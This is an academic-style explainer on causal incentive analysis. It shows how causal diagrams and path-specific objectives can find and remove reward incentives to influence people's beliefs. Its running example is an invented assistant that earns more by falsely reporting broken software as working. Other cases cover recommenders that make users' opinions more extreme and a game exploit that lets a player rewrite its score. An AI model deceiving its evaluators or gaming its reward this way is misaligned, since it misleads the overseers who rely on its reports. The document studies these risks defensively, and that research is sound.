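# Finding and Removing Incentives to Deceive with Causal Diagrams and Path-Specific Objectives

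## Causal models, incentives and deception: the background

Developers train many AI systems with rewards. The system acts, a procedure scores the result, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more common. Often the score depends on what a person believes about the result, so a system can score higher by changing that belief than by improving its work. Causal incentive analysis is a line of AI safety research that studies this problem with diagrams. A researcher draws the variables in a training process and the causal links between them, then marks the variable the system chooses and the one training tries to increase. She then checks whether the system could gain reward by influencing another variable, such as a person's belief. If it could, she can rewrite the objective so that reward gained along that causal path no longer counts.

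The approach draws on two older fields. Causal inference, as the computer scientist Judea Pearl developed it, provides a way to calculate what would happen, or would have happened, if somebody changed one part of a system. Decision analysis provides the influence diagram, which shows a choice, the information behind it and the outcomes that matter. AI researchers combined the two because of cases like content recommendation. Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022), in *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, point out that a recommender can perform well by making its users' preferences more predictable instead of serving the tastes they already have. Fixing this with a better reward function is hard because somebody would have to write down which preferences users ought to have.

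### The report example

In an invented example, a piece of software works with probability 0.7. An AI assistant inspects it, sees whether it works, and reports either "works" or "broken" to an evaluator. The evaluator has no other information and believes the report. The assistant receives a reward of 1 if the evaluator believes that the software works, plus 0.2 if an automatic check of the software's logs finds that the report was true.

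| Software | Report | Reward from the belief | Reward from the log check | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| works | "works" | 1 | 0.2 | 1.2 |
| works | "broken" | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| broken | "works" | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| broken | "broken" | 0 | 0.2 | 0.2 |

An honest assistant gets 1.2 when the software works and 0.2 when it does not, so its average is 0.7 × 1.2 + 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.90. An assistant that always reports "works" gets 1.2 in the good case and 1 in the bad one, so its average is 0.7 × 1.2 + 0.3 × 1 = 1.14. The 0.24 difference comes entirely from the 30% of cases in which the software is broken, where a false report earns 0.8 more than a true one even though the log check rewards true reports.

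### Structural causal models

A structural causal model is a set of equations, one for each variable. Each equation gives the variable as a function of its direct causes and of a noise term, which stands for everything the model leaves out. Write *S* for the state of the software, *R* for the report, *B* for what the evaluator believes and *U* for the reward. The report example then becomes

$$S = E_S, \qquad R = \pi(S), \qquad B = R, \qquad U = [B = \text{works}] + 0.2\,[R = S].$$

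Here $E_S$ is the noise term, which equals "works" with probability 0.7, and $\pi$ is the assistant's rule for turning what it sees into a report. A square bracket equals 1 if the statement inside it is true and 0 otherwise. The last two equations have no noise term because the evaluator always believes the report and the log check never errs.

Carey's Oxford doctoral thesis, *Incentives and AI Safety in Causal Models* (2024), requires that no variable in such a model cause itself through any chain of equations, and that the noise terms be independent of one another. If a rumour about the software could sway both the inspection and the evaluator, for example, their noise terms would not be independent, and the modeller would have to give the rumour its own variable.

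An intervention sets a variable from outside by replacing its equation with a constant and leaving the other equations unchanged. Pearl writes this as do(*B* = works). Setting a variable differs from observing it. With an honest assistant, an outsider who sees that the evaluator believes the software works can conclude that it does. If someone persuades the evaluator of this by other means, the software still works with probability only 0.7, because changing the belief affects the reward but not the software.

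The potential response of a variable is the value it would take under an intervention, with the noise terms held at their actual values. It is usually written with a subscript, so $B_{R=\text{broken}}$ is what the evaluator would believe if the report were "broken". Potential responses can also be nested. For example, $U_{B_{R=\text{broken}}}$ is the reward that would follow if the evaluator believed what she would have believed after the report "broken", while the report itself stayed as it was.

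If the software is broken and the assistant reports "works", the actual reward is 1. Had the report been "broken", the reward would have been $U_{R=\text{broken}} = 0.2$, all of it from the log check. To compute the nested quantity, we take the belief that the other report would have produced, which is "broken", and put it into the reward equation with the report that the assistant actually sent. Neither that belief nor the false report earns anything, so the result is 0. Only the nested quantity isolates what the report earns through the belief. Both the formal test for an incentive and the path-specific objective, which credits an action only for its effects along chosen causal paths, use quantities of this kind.

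Pearl sorts causal questions into three levels: what occurs together, what happens under an intervention, and what would have happened in a particular case had things gone differently. Questions at the third level, called counterfactuals, need more than experiments alone can supply. Carey illustrates this with a sprinkler and a lawn, and the same structure applies to evaluators who do not always believe what they read. Imagine an experiment in which 90% of evaluators believe in the software after the report "works" and 10% do so after the report "broken". These figures fit a population in which 90% follow the report and 10% believe its opposite. They also fit one in which 80% follow the report, 10% believe in the software whatever they read and 10% never do. An experiment that only varies the report and counts the beliefs cannot distinguish the two populations. Now take an evaluator who read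 "works" and believes in the software. The probability that she would also have believed in it after reading "broken" is zero in the first population and 0.1 / 0.9, or one in nine, in the second.

### Causal influence diagrams

The assistant's training determines the equation for the report, whereas nature fixes the others. A causal influence diagram marks this difference. It is a directed graph without cycles, in which arrows run from causes to effects and there are three kinds of nodes. Decision nodes, usually drawn as rectangles, are the variables that an agent chooses. Utility nodes, usually drawn as diamonds, are the quantities whose sum the agent is meant to maximize. The rest are chance nodes, which later papers call structure nodes. In the report example, *R* is the decision node, *U* is the utility node, and *S* and *B* are chance nodes.

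An arrow into a decision node is an information link, often drawn as a dotted line, and it shows what the agent can observe when it decides. In *Understanding Agent Incentives using Causal Influence Diagrams*, Everitt, Ortega and colleagues (2019) give the example of a system that recommends a daily calorie intake to improve a user's fitness. The best recommendation depends on the user's physical activity, which the system cannot measure. It observes only the step count from a fitness tracker, so the diagram has an information link to the recommendation from the step count but not from physical activity.

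Information can be available to a system without being useful. Everitt and colleagues add an estimate of walking distance, which a program computes from the step count alone. The system gains nothing by reading this estimate, because the step count already contains all the information in it.

A policy is a rule that gives a decision, or a probability for each possible decision, for everything the agent might observe. It supplies the decision node's equation, which completes the structural causal model. One can then compute the policy's expected utility, which is the average total reward, weighted by probability. A policy is optimal if no other policy has a higher expected utility. The assistant has four policies that involve no chance. Honesty earns 0.90, always reporting "works" earns 1.14, always reporting "broken" earns 0.06, and reporting the opposite of the truth earns 0.30. Mixing them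 at random earns an average of these figures, so always reporting "works" is optimal. This policy does not use the information link, so the assistant could follow it without looking at the software.

The graph shows which variables can affect which others, and many sets of equations can fit the same graph. For example, raising the log bonus from 0.2 to 2 would make honesty optimal without changing any arrows. The graph alone can therefore show only what is possible under some set of equations that fits it. Determining what a given system gains from a given act also requires the equations.

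### Incentive, intention and behaviour

In everyday talk about AI systems, people conflate what an objective rewards, what a system aims at and what it does. The method works directly only on the objective, so what we can claim about it depends on keeping these three separate.

An incentive is a property of the objective and the environment together. In the report example, there is an incentive to influence the evaluator's belief because the report can change the belief and the belief changes the reward. This is true before anyone has trained an assistant. In *Incentives from a causal perspective*, Everitt, Fox and colleagues value incentives because they shape behaviour and can be studied without a full understanding of a system's internal workings. But an incentive doesn't guarantee the corresponding behaviour, because definitions of incentives refer to optimal policies. A half-trained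 assistant that has never tried a false report may remain honest even though dishonesty would earn more reward.

An agent's intention is its reason for acting as it does. Most of this literature uses a definition that goes back to Joseph Halpern and Max Kleiman-Weiner and doesn't rely on inner experience. The definition compares the agent's policy with an alternative that earns less. If the alternative would do at least as well once a certain outcome were guaranteed, then the agent preferred its actual policy because of that outcome, and it intended to bring the outcome about. For example, the assistant that always reports "works" could have been honest instead. If the evaluator were guaranteed to believe in the software whatever the report, honesty would earn 1 + 0.2 = 1.2, which is more than the 1.14 from always reporting "works", so the assistant would have no reason to misreport. By this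 test, it intends to make the evaluator believe that the software works.

Carey adds a mirror-image test, which removes the influence from the actual policy instead of granting its result to the alternative. The test holds the evaluator's belief at what honest reporting would have produced. Always reporting "works" then earns 0.7 from the belief and 0.14 from the log check. The total of 0.84 is below the 0.90 for honesty, so the conclusion is the same as in the first test.

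Incentive and intention can still differ, because Carey defines an incentive using a model of how things are and an intention using a model of what the agent believes. If the evaluator never opened the reports, there would be no incentive to shape her belief through them, but an assistant that wrongly believed she read them could still intend to do so. Farquhar and colleagues assume that an agent which has an incentive to control a variable, and does influence it, does so intentionally. This lets them ignore the agent's model and learning algorithm, which is convenient with large neural networks, but it also means that their notion of intention provides no independent evidence about what goes on inside a trained system.

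Behaviour can have effects that nobody intended. The honest assistant changes the evaluator's beliefs every time it files a report. Carey describes a recommender that shows persuasive videos only because the user already likes to click on them. The videos may shift the user's opinions, but the shift contributes nothing to the clicks. It is a side effect, so removing the incentive to change opinions would not remove it.

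### A working definition of deception

To deceive someone is to intentionally cause them to hold a false belief that one does not hold oneself. Sahbane, Ward and Åslund (2023), in *Experiments with Detecting and Mitigating AI Deception*, take this definition from philosophy and define each part so that it can be checked from behaviour. An agent believes a proposition if it acts as though it had observed the proposition to be true, and would have acted differently on observing it to be false. Intention is defined in terms of guaranteed outcomes, as above. One agent deceives another about a proposition if it intentionally causes the other's decision, the other falsely believes the proposition, and the first agent does not believe it.

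Sahbane and colleagues illustrate the definition with a small war game. A signaller is strong with probability 0.9 and weak otherwise. It knows its type and either defends or retreats, watched by an opponent who wants to attack only a weak signaller. The signaller gains 2 if it is not attacked, and 1 if it defends when strong or retreats when weak. Since most signallers are strong, the opponent does best to attack only those that retreat. A weak signaller therefore gets 1 by retreating and 2 by defending, so it defends, and the opponent wrongly treats it as strong. If the opponent were certain not to attack, the weak signaller would retreat and get 3. This shows that it was defending in order to prevent the attack, so the example meets all the conditions of the definition.

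The assistant that always reports "works" also meets them in the 30% of cases in which the software is broken. The behavioural test requires the evaluator to have a decision, such as whether to release the software, that depends on what she believes. An evaluator who would release it regardless has no belief on the matter in this sense, so nobody can deceive her about it. The assistant does not believe that the software works, because it would send the same report whether it saw that the software worked or that it was broken. An assistant that reported "works" without looking would also count as a deceiver, since the definition requires only that the deceiver lack the belief, not that it believe the contrary.

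Honest error is not deception under this definition. If a faulty inspection tool shows broken software as working, an assistant that passes on the result spreads a false belief, but it holds that belief too. A true report sent for a bad reason is not deception either. When the software works, the assistant sends the same report, with the same aim, as when it deceives the evaluator about broken software, but her resulting belief is true. The reward for changing her belief is 1 in both cases. An objective can therefore reward influencing beliefs in general without specifically rewarding deception, and a method that removes the incentive to influence beliefs affects more than deception.

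### From influence diagrams to path-specific objectives

Decision analysts introduced influence diagrams in the 1970s and 1980s to help people make decisions. In 2002 the statistician Philip Dawid combined them with structural equations. Tom Everitt, a researcher at the AI company DeepMind, and his co-authors applied the combination to AI incentives in the 2019 paper with the fitness tracker. They asked which variables an agent would gain from observing and which from controlling, and showed how to answer both questions from the graph.

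Their account of control was too broad, because it included variables that an agent would like to control but cannot affect. For example, the report assistant would gain from working software, since its average rises from 1.14 to 1.2 when *S* is fixed at "works", but its report cannot repair the software. *Agent Incentives* (2021), by Everitt and a partly different group of co-authors, fixed this with the instrumental control incentive, which is present only where an agent's decision can change its utility by changing the variable. On this account, the assistant has an incentive to control the evaluator's belief but not the software.

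In 2022, Farquhar and colleagues moved from finding incentives to removing them. They called parts of the world "delicate" if a reward for them is hard to specify and deliberate action can easily harm them, as with a person's political beliefs. They proposed path-specific objectives as a general way to train agents that have no incentive to control these delicate parts. They also argued that several earlier proposals, including remedies for agents that tamper with their own reward, were special cases of the same idea and shared an unstated assumption that the delicate part of the world will survive an agent's unintended effects on it.

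In 2025 Carey and co-authors published a journal-length revision of *Incentives for Responsiveness, Instrumental Control and Impact* (2020). It updates the 2021 material and extends the analysis to agents that make several decisions. It also adds the impact incentive, which covers the variables an agent will affect "intentionally or otherwise" and so gives side effects their own formal definition.

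## Drawing the causal diagram of a training process

The later steps of the method (testing for an incentive, choosing what to rule out and writing the new objective) all refer to the diagram's nodes and arrows. If the modeller leaves out an arrow, she may approve an objective that rewards influencing beliefs. The safest way to draw the diagram is to start from the reward and work backwards.

### From the reward back to the decision

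The modeller first names the decision, which is the output that training adjusts (the report *R* in the report example). *Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) defines an agent, roughly, as something that would change its behaviour if its actions had different consequences. By this definition, the finished system is often not an agent. A thermostat behaves the same way after somebody replaces the heater with a cooler, although its designers would have built it differently had they known about the change. Most policies trained by reinforcement learning (trial and reward) are like the thermostat, because they stay fixed once training ends. The diagram therefore describes the system together with the process that trains it.

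Next she writes down the number that the training code calculates as reward, which may differ from what the developers want. The developers of the report assistant presumably want the evaluator to know whether the software works. If the modeller used this as the utility, with 1 for a correct belief and 0 for a wrong one, honesty would score 1 and always reporting "works" would score 0.7 on average. The assistant would then have no reason to lie. It does have a reason under the actual reward, which is given for a favourable belief whether or not that belief is correct.

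The modeller works backwards from the reward. For each variable, she asks what directly changes it, and she stops when she reaches the decision or something the decision cannot affect. In the example, one part of the reward comes from the log check, which depends on the report and the state of the software. The rest comes from the evaluator's belief, which depends on the report. Beliefs are easy to overlook because a rating or a click looks like direct evidence about the system's work. Whenever a person gives feedback, the modeller should put a node for what that person believes between the system's output and the feedback.

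Kenton and colleagues propose testing a doubtful arrow by holding every other variable fixed, changing only the supposed cause, and checking whether the supposed effect changes. To test for an arrow from the software to the evaluator's belief, one would send her the same report whether the software worked or was broken. In the example her belief would not change, so there is no such arrow.

Finally, the modeller draws an information link to the decision from everything the system can observe when it decides. The complete diagram of the report example has four nodes.

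| Node | Kind | Arrows from |
|---|---|---|
| *S*, state of the software | chance | none |
| *R*, report | decision | *S* (information link) |
| *B*, evaluator's belief | chance | *R* |
| *U*, reward | utility | *B*, *R*, *S* |

Two directed paths lead from the report to the reward. The path *R* → *U* represents the reward for a report that the log check finds true, and the path *R* → *B* → *U* represents the reward the assistant gets through the evaluator's belief.

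The choice of nodes matters as much as the choice of arrows. Kenton and colleagues require a clear way to measure and set each variable. Each variable's values must cover every possibility without overlapping, and no value of one variable may exclude a value of another by definition. For instance, the report diagram should not have a separate node for whether the evaluator is misinformed, because *S* and *B* already determine that.

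### Clicks and predicted clicks

*The Incentives that Shape Behaviour* (Carey, Langlois and colleagues, 2020) applies this kind of diagram to a system that selects posts for a social media user. The decision is which posts to show, and the reward is the number of clicks over some period. The posts can change the user's opinions, which affect what she clicks on. A path therefore leads from the posts through her opinions to the reward, and the system may increase its reward by making her opinions more extreme or easier to predict.

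Little can be done to stop posts from influencing a user's opinions, so Carey and colleagues change the reward. It is now the number of clicks that a model predicts from the user's original opinions. Posts still change her opinions, but no arrow leads from the changed opinions to the reward.

An invented example shows the difference. A system shows a user two posts, one after the other, each either calm or provocative. She clicks on a calm post with probability 0.5, whatever she has seen before. She clicks on a first provocative post with probability 0.4, but seeing it raises the probability that she clicks on a second one to 0.9.

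| Posts shown | Actual clicks, on average | Clicks predicted from original opinions |
|---|---|---|
| two calm | 0.5 + 0.5 = 1.0 | 0.5 + 0.5 = 1.0 |
| one of each | 0.5 + 0.4 = 0.9 | 0.5 + 0.4 = 0.9 |
| two provocative | 0.4 + 0.9 = 1.3 | 0.4 + 0.4 = 0.8 |

A system rewarded for actual clicks does best by showing the user two provocative posts, because the first changes how she responds to the second. If it is rewarded for predicted clicks instead, it does best by showing her two calm ones.

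This works only if the prediction leaves out the effect of changed opinions. Carey and colleagues suggest a prediction model that treats posts as independent of one another, or one that developers train by showing each user a single post. In the invented case, treating posts as independent is not enough. If the developers fit the model to records of users who each saw two posts of the same kind, the average click rate on provocative posts would be (0.4 + 0.9) / 2 = 0.65. The model would then predict 1.3 clicks for two provocative posts, which is the figure the new reward was meant to exclude. With one post per user, the estimate would be 0.4 and the problem would not arise.

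### When one rule depends on another

The diagram of the predicted-clicks system looks the same whether the developers fit the model to contaminated or clean records. Kenton and colleagues regard this as a serious problem for the whole approach, since we cannot identify which incentives are present from a graph that allows two interpretations. They note that developers commonly fit such models to past user data.

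Their solution adds a second kind of node, called a mechanism, for the rule by which each variable responds to its direct causes. An arrow from one mechanism to another means changing the first rule changes the second. Their simplest example is a mouse that chooses to go left or right on ice. It slips to the opposite side a quarter of the time, and the cheese is on the right with probability 0.9. Going right gets the cheese with probability 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.7. If an experimenter put the cheese on the right only one time in ten, and the mouse could learn this over repeated trials, it would start going left. So there is an arrow from the rule for placing the cheese to the mouse's decision rule.

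Arrows into decision rules are normal because agents adapt, but arrows into other rules cause problems. For example, if the developers fit the click model to past user data, the way people's opinions respond to posts affects the rule that calculates predicted clicks, and this rule affects the system's policy. The system therefore adapts to how it influences people, even though the ordinary diagram has no path through their changed opinions to the reward.

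Kenton and colleagues conclude that a graph-based incentive analysis can be trusted only when no mechanism other than a decision rule has an incoming arrow. For each node that is not a decision, the modeller should therefore ask whether its rule would change if something else in the diagram worked differently. The log check in the report example passes this test because it compares the report with the software's logs. It would fail if the developers had trained it to imitate evaluators' past verdicts. The path *R* → *U* would then also carry evaluators' responses to reports, but the diagram would look the same.

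### Repeated decisions and several learners

The simplest incentive tests cover only one decision, but most systems make many. Everitt, Fox and colleagues describe two ways to apply the tests to these systems. The modeller can examine one decision and assume that all the others follow fixed policies, or she can treat the entire policy as a single decision, made in advance, that selects a rule for every occasion.

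Suppose the report assistant writes a report every week and the evaluator's trust carries over from week to week. If the modeller examines only the first report and assumes a fixed policy for the later ones, she finds paths from that report through the evaluator's trust to the rewards of later weeks. If she treats the whole policy as one decision, she still finds an incentive to influence the evaluator, but she can no longer tell which week's report creates it. Decisions can be merged this way only if they all belong to the same agent.

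Holding other policies fixed is a mistake when they would adapt. An evaluator who notices that every report reads "works" will stop relying on the reports, and the equation *B* = *R* will no longer hold. Her rule for forming beliefs then depends on the assistant's policy, which violates the condition on mechanisms. The modeller has to treat her as a second agent, and the single-agent results are no longer sufficient. Everitt, Fox and colleagues add that extra information can lower an agent's expected utility when others know the agent has it and act more cautiously. The single-agent diagram remains adequate if evaluators judge each report without learning how the assistant has behaved before.

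One AI system can also contain several learners. In actor-critic learning, a common form of reinforcement learning, a critic learns to predict the reward for each action, and an actor learns to choose the action with the highest prediction. If the developers train the report assistant this way and the software is broken, an accurate critic predicts a reward of 1 for the report "works" and 0.2 for "broken", so the actor reports "works".

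The actor's own utility, however, is the critic's prediction, which depends on the critic's output and the chosen report but not on what the evaluator later believes. If we examine only the actor's decision and utility, we therefore find no path through her belief, even though the actor behaves as if it were trying to change it. Kenton and colleagues also discuss a seemingly reasonable diagram in which only the critic is an agent. It leads to the false conclusion that the system is not trying to influence the state of the world or the reward.

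They argue that a correct detailed diagram needs two agents, the actor and the critic, and that researchers would have to develop a notion of incentive that applies to both together. In the meantime, a coarser diagram avoids the error. It omits the critic and treats the actor and critic as one system with one decision, the action, and one utility, the actual reward. In the report example, this restores the path *R* → *B* → *U*.

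### Why data alone cannot supply the arrows

Records of a system's past behaviour are seldom enough to determine the diagram. Suppose the developers have records only from an honest report assistant, and the evaluator's belief always matches the report. She may believe whatever she reads, or she may ignore the reports and test the software herself. Both explanations fit the records. If she believes the reports, always reporting "works" scores higher than honesty. If she tests the software herself, her belief doesn't depend on the report, and always reporting "works" scores only 0.84, compared with 0.90 for honesty. To find out which explanation is right, someone would have to change a report and see whether her belief changes.

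Miller, Milli and Hardt (2019), in *Strategic Classification is Causal Modeling in Disguise*, prove a related result about people who adapt to a classifier. In their main example, a company screens software engineers partly by their contributions to open-source projects. Applicants who learn this will contribute more. If contributing makes people more skilled, the company has encouraged them to improve. If skilled people merely tend to contribute more, applicants can raise their scores without getting any better, which the paper calls gaming. Contributions and skill are correlated in the same way in both cases.

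Their theorem concerns a modeller who knows which variables are directly linked but not which way the arrows point. She also has a procedure that designs a classifier to make people improve a given quality, or reports failure if no such classifier exists. For a link between *X* and *Y*, she asks for a classifier that makes people improve *Y*, and sets the costs so that people will directly change only *X*. The procedure succeeds if *X* causes *Y* and fails if *Y* causes *X*, so one request per link gives her the direction of every arrow. Observational data generally cannot determine these directions, so any procedure that reliably designs such incentives must already contain causal knowledge.

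The proof assumes that whenever *X* causes *Y*, some change to *X* raises *Y* on average. This assumption fails, for example, if *Y* is *X* multiplied by independent noise that averages zero. Miller and colleagues say their proof is not a hardness result as such, because nothing prevents a designer from working out the causal relationships.

Carey and colleagues cite the paper for the claim that nobody can infer incentives without causal assumptions. That claim goes beyond the theorem, which covers people's incentives to improve under a classifier, not an AI system's incentives to influence people. Everitt, Fox and colleagues list the extension to other kinds of incentives as open work. For the incentive to influence beliefs, the two explanations of the evaluator's behaviour support a more modest claim, that the same records can fit both a world in which the system gains by lying and one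 in which it does not.

### Common errors

Omitting an arrow is the most dangerous error because it can hide an incentive. Everitt and colleagues give the example of a question-answering system that is rewarded when its answer proves correct. Its developers might think of it as a passive forecaster and draw no arrow from its answer to the events it predicts. But people read the answers, and if a respected system predicts that a company will go bankrupt, investors may withdraw their money and make the prediction come true. Tracing backwards from the reward reveals this path, because the reward depends on what happens to the company, which depends partly on the answer.

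Some influences are harder to foresee, and a diagram cannot rule out those its author never considered. Everitt and colleagues mention a demonstration that the right sequence of moves can make the game Super Mario run arbitrary code. An AI player could in principle use this to rewrite its own score, but few modellers would have drawn an arrow from the player's moves to the calculation of the score.

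Nodes can also be too coarse. If the modeller of the report example merged the evaluator's belief and the log check into one node called "feedback", she would still find a path from the report to the reward, but she could not remove the reward for changing beliefs without also removing the reward for telling the truth. To remove one influence and keep another, she needs a separate node for each. The right level of detail depends on the question, and in the actor-critic case the coarser diagram worked better.

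Giving two variables separate nodes helps less when one is a proxy for the other. Carey and colleagues warn that the absence of an incentive on one variable then means little in practice. Suppose a content system is rewarded through its users' anger but not through their political opinions. If the posts that make people angry also make their opinions more extreme, the system may choose much the same posts as it would if it were rewarded through both.

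Another mistake is to draw the policy as another event in the diagram. Kenton and colleagues found this mistake in earlier work on systems whose actions a human can override. The diagram had an arrow from the override to the policy, which readers could take to mean that the system sees the override before it acts. The system only adapts to overrides during training, so the arrow should connect mechanisms.

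### Software and automated construction

Once the diagram is drawn, software can do some of the remaining work. The library PyCID implements part of the influence-diagram framework. *The Design and Composition of Structural Causal Decision Processes* (Benthall and Lujan, 2026) presents a related framework and a software project called scikit-agent. Models in this related framework can include limits on what an agent may choose and inputs whose distribution the modeller leaves unspecified. The modeller can also join small models into larger ones, or repeat a model over time with a discount on later rewards.

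This can simplify problems with several decisions. In one of Benthall and Lujan's examples, a consumer decides how much to spend in each of two periods. Only her savings connect the periods, so the software can solve the second period first and use the result to solve the first. The framework would suit an assistant that reports every week to an evaluator with fixed habits. It does not yet cover an evaluator who adapts, because Benthall and Lujan leave models with several agents to future work.

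Finding the diagram automatically is harder, but Kenton and colleagues give an algorithm that does it by applying the test for arrows to all variables and mechanisms. To tell goals from means, the algorithm disconnects a variable from its effects and checks whether the agent still responds to changes in that variable's mechanism. When the mouse's position no longer affects whether it gets the cheese, the mouse stops responding to how slippery the ice is, so its position is only a means. The mouse still responds to changes in where the cheese is likely to be, even though getting the cheese has no further effects, so getting the cheese is its goal.

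The algorithm provably recovers the correct diagram under five assumptions, including that every agent responds optimally to every change and that experimenters can impose any rule on any variable. It fails when a human and a robot share a single goal, because it then treats them as one agent. Most trained AI systems must also be retrained after each change to a rule, because a finished policy cannot adapt. The procedure is therefore most practical in simulations that take little compute or as a thought experiment. According to *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (2024), its result also depends arbitrarily on whether the modeller includes mechanism nodes, and it assumes that the agents' utilities are already among the variables.

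*A Causal Markov Condition for Value* (Vassend, 2026) describes an algorithm that automates a smaller task. The modeller supplies a causal graph and a list of the variables that have value in themselves. For each listed variable, the algorithm adds a value node and draws arrows to it from that variable and its direct effects. In the report example, the modeller would supply the graph *S* → *R* → *B* and list *S* and *B*. The algorithm would then draw one value node with an arrow from *B* and another with arrows from *S* and *R*, matching the two parts of the assistant's reward.

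The algorithm does not check the graph it receives. If the modeller forgot the arrow from *R* to *B*, the algorithm would still draw the same two value nodes, but the path through the evaluator's belief would be missing. Vassend also requires the graph to include every shared effect of any two of its variables. For example, an antibiotic and a patient's risk factor may together cause an adverse reaction. If the modeller omits the reaction, the diagram does not show why the risk factor matters to the decision to give the drug.

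## Checking whether the objective rewards influencing beliefs

Once the diagram is complete, the modeller can check whether the system could gain reward by changing what the evaluator believes. This is possible only if the system's decision affects the belief and the belief affects the reward. Value of control, a measure that decision analysts introduced in the 1980s, covers only the effect on the reward. AI researchers later defined the instrumental control incentive to cover both effects.

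### Value of control

A variable has value of control if the agent could earn more with the power to set it. Let $g$ be a new equation for the variable $X$, using only the causes that $X$ already has in the diagram. Then $X$ has value of control if

$$\max_{\pi}\, \mathbb{E}_{\pi}[U] \;<\; \max_{\pi,\,g}\, \mathbb{E}_{\pi}[U_{g}].$$

The left side is the most the agent can earn on average by choosing only its policy. The right side is the most it could earn on average if it also chose the equation for $X$.

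In the report example, the left side is 1.14. The right side is 1.2 for the software. It is also 1.2 for the belief, because an assistant that could make the evaluator believe in the software no matter what it reported would report honestly. The software and the belief therefore have the same value of control, 0.06, although the assistant can influence only the belief. Carey and colleagues illustrate the problem with a chess program, which would always gain from its opponent resigning immediately, even if it had no way to cause this.

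The measure can also be zero when an agent already has all the control it needs. Without the log check, the assistant would get the maximum reward of 1 by always reporting "works". More control over the belief would not increase that reward, even though all of it would come from the belief.

A graph allows value of control for a variable exactly when a directed path leads from that variable to a utility node without using information links that cannot help the agent. Everitt, Fox and colleagues give the example of Mr Jones, who decides whether to water his lawn after reading the weather forecast and noticing whether the newspaper has arrived. He would gain from controlling the weather or making the forecast more accurate, but not from controlling the newspaper's arrival, because its only path to the grass runs through his decision and it tells him nothing about the weather.

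### The instrumental control incentive

*Agent Incentives* replaces unlimited power over a variable with the power that the agent's decision actually gives it. Suppose the agent has observed $o$ and is about to decide. There is an instrumental control incentive on $X$ in this situation if, for every optimal policy $\pi^*$, some alternative decision $d$ gives

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi^*}[U_{X_d} \mid o] \;\neq\; \mathbb{E}_{\pi^*}[U \mid o].$$

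The right side is the reward the agent expects from its actual decision. The left side is the reward it would expect if $X$ took the value it would have had under $d$ and the decision's other effects stayed the same. If the two sides differ, part of the agent's reward depends on how its decision changes $X$.

In the report example with broken software, the right side is 1, the reward for the optimal report "works". The left side is 0, the nested reward when the report stays the same but the evaluator believes what she would have believed after an honest report. The two sides differ, so there is an instrumental control incentive on her belief. When the software works, the same change in belief lowers the reward from 1.2 to 0.2. A different report would not change the state of the software, so for that variable the two sides are equal and there is no incentive.

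Everitt, Fox and colleagues explain the formula by imagining that the agent has two copies of its decision. One copy affects the world only through $X$, and the other has all the remaining effects. There is an incentive on $X$ if the choice of the first copy affects the reward. The report assistant would have one report for the evaluator and another for the log check. If the software is broken, it would send "works" to the evaluator and "broken" to the log check, for a total reward of 1.2. The evaluator's copy contributes 1 of this, so its choice affects the reward.

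The difference between the two sides is what Pearl calls a natural indirect effect, the part of a decision's effect that passes through a chosen variable.

### The graphical test and its proof

Applying the formula requires the model's equations, but the modeller can check whether an incentive is possible from the graph alone. In a diagram with one decision, an instrumental control incentive on $X$ is possible if and only if a directed path leads from the decision through $X$ to a utility node. $X$ can be that utility node, so the reward itself always meets this condition if the decision can affect it.

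In the report diagram, the path *R* → *B* → *U* passes through the evaluator's belief, so the system may have an incentive to influence that belief. It cannot have an incentive to influence the software, because no path leads from *R* to *S*. Likewise, the recommender rewarded for predicted clicks has no incentive to change the user's opinions, but it still has an incentive to increase predicted clicks, and so to choose posts the user would like.

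An incentive requires a path from the decision through $X$ to a utility node. Suppose there is no such path. Then either the decision has no path to $X$, or $X$ has no path to any utility node, since two such paths could be joined into one through $X$. In the first case, changing the decision does not change $X$, so $X_d = X$. In the second, changing $X$ does not change the reward. Either way, $U_{X_d} = U$ for every setting of the noise terms, so the two averages in the definition are equal.

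The other half of the proof starts from a path and constructs a model in which the incentive exists. Carey lets every variable on the path take the value 0 or 1 and copy the variable before it, and sets all other variables to 0. The reward then equals the decision, so the agent chooses 1 and receives a reward of 1. If $X$ instead takes the value it would have had under the decision 0, the later variables copy this 0 and the reward falls to 0. In the report diagram, the construction produces a model with no log check, an evaluator who believes every report, and an assistant whose reward depends only on her belief.

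A missing path rules out the incentive under every set of equations that fits the graph, but a path means only that at least one such set produces the incentive. The real system may have different equations.

Carey extends the negative result to agents that make several decisions. The modeller picks one decision and treats the others as chance nodes. If no path leads from the chosen decision through $X$ to a utility node, the agent has no incentive to control $X$ with that decision, whatever policy governs the others. If there is such a path, whether the agent has an incentive can depend on those other policies. Carey's example is a combination lock that opens on the digits 9 and 9, with a reward of 1 for opening it. The agent has an incentive to control the second digit if it enters 9 first, but not if it enters 8 first, because the lock then stays shut whatever the second digit is.

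### What a path leaves open

Four variants of the report example show how much the equations matter. The original example and all four variants fit the same diagram, although some don't use one of its arrows. For each version, the table gives the best report when the software is broken, the average reward for that report, and the average reward if only the evaluator's belief changes to what the opposite report would have produced.

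| Version | Best report | Reward | Reward after the switch | Incentive on belief |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| original example | "works" | 1 | 0 | yes |
| log check pays 2 instead of 0.2 | "broken" | 2 | 3 | yes |
| reward of 1 for a correct belief, no log check | "broken" | 1 | 0 | yes |
| half of all evaluators believe the opposite of the report | "broken" | 0.7 | 0.7 | no |
| reward from the log check only | "broken" | 0.2 | 0.2 | no |

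In the version with contrary evaluators, every evaluator's belief depends on the report. The assistant cannot tell who will believe the report and who will believe the opposite, so either report produces a favourable belief half the time. These effects cancel out on average, and the log check makes honesty optimal. If the assistant could tell the two kinds of evaluator apart, it could send each one the report that would make her believe in the software, and the incentive would return.

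The version with the larger log bonus has an incentive on the belief even though its optimal policy is honest. The definition only requires the two sides to differ, and here the switch would raise the reward from 2 to 3. The assistant would gain from a favourable belief, but it would lose the log bonus of 2 by making the false report that produces that belief.

### Teaching and deceiving

In the version that rewards a correct belief, the best report is honest, as the developers want. The test still gives the same numbers as in the original example, where the best report is a lie, because an honest report also earns its reward by changing what the evaluator believes. Similarly, a tutoring system that scores well when its pupils answer exam questions correctly earns its score by changing what the pupils believe. An objective that ignored this path would remove the incentive to teach.

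*A Causal Perspective on AI Deception in Games* (Ward, Toni and Belardinelli, 2022) separates the two cases by treating the person as a second player who makes her own decision. It starts from a Nash equilibrium, a combination of policies in which no player could do better by changing only their own. An agent has an incentive to influence a variable if the variable would have turned out differently had the agent followed some worse policy and the other players adjusted to it.

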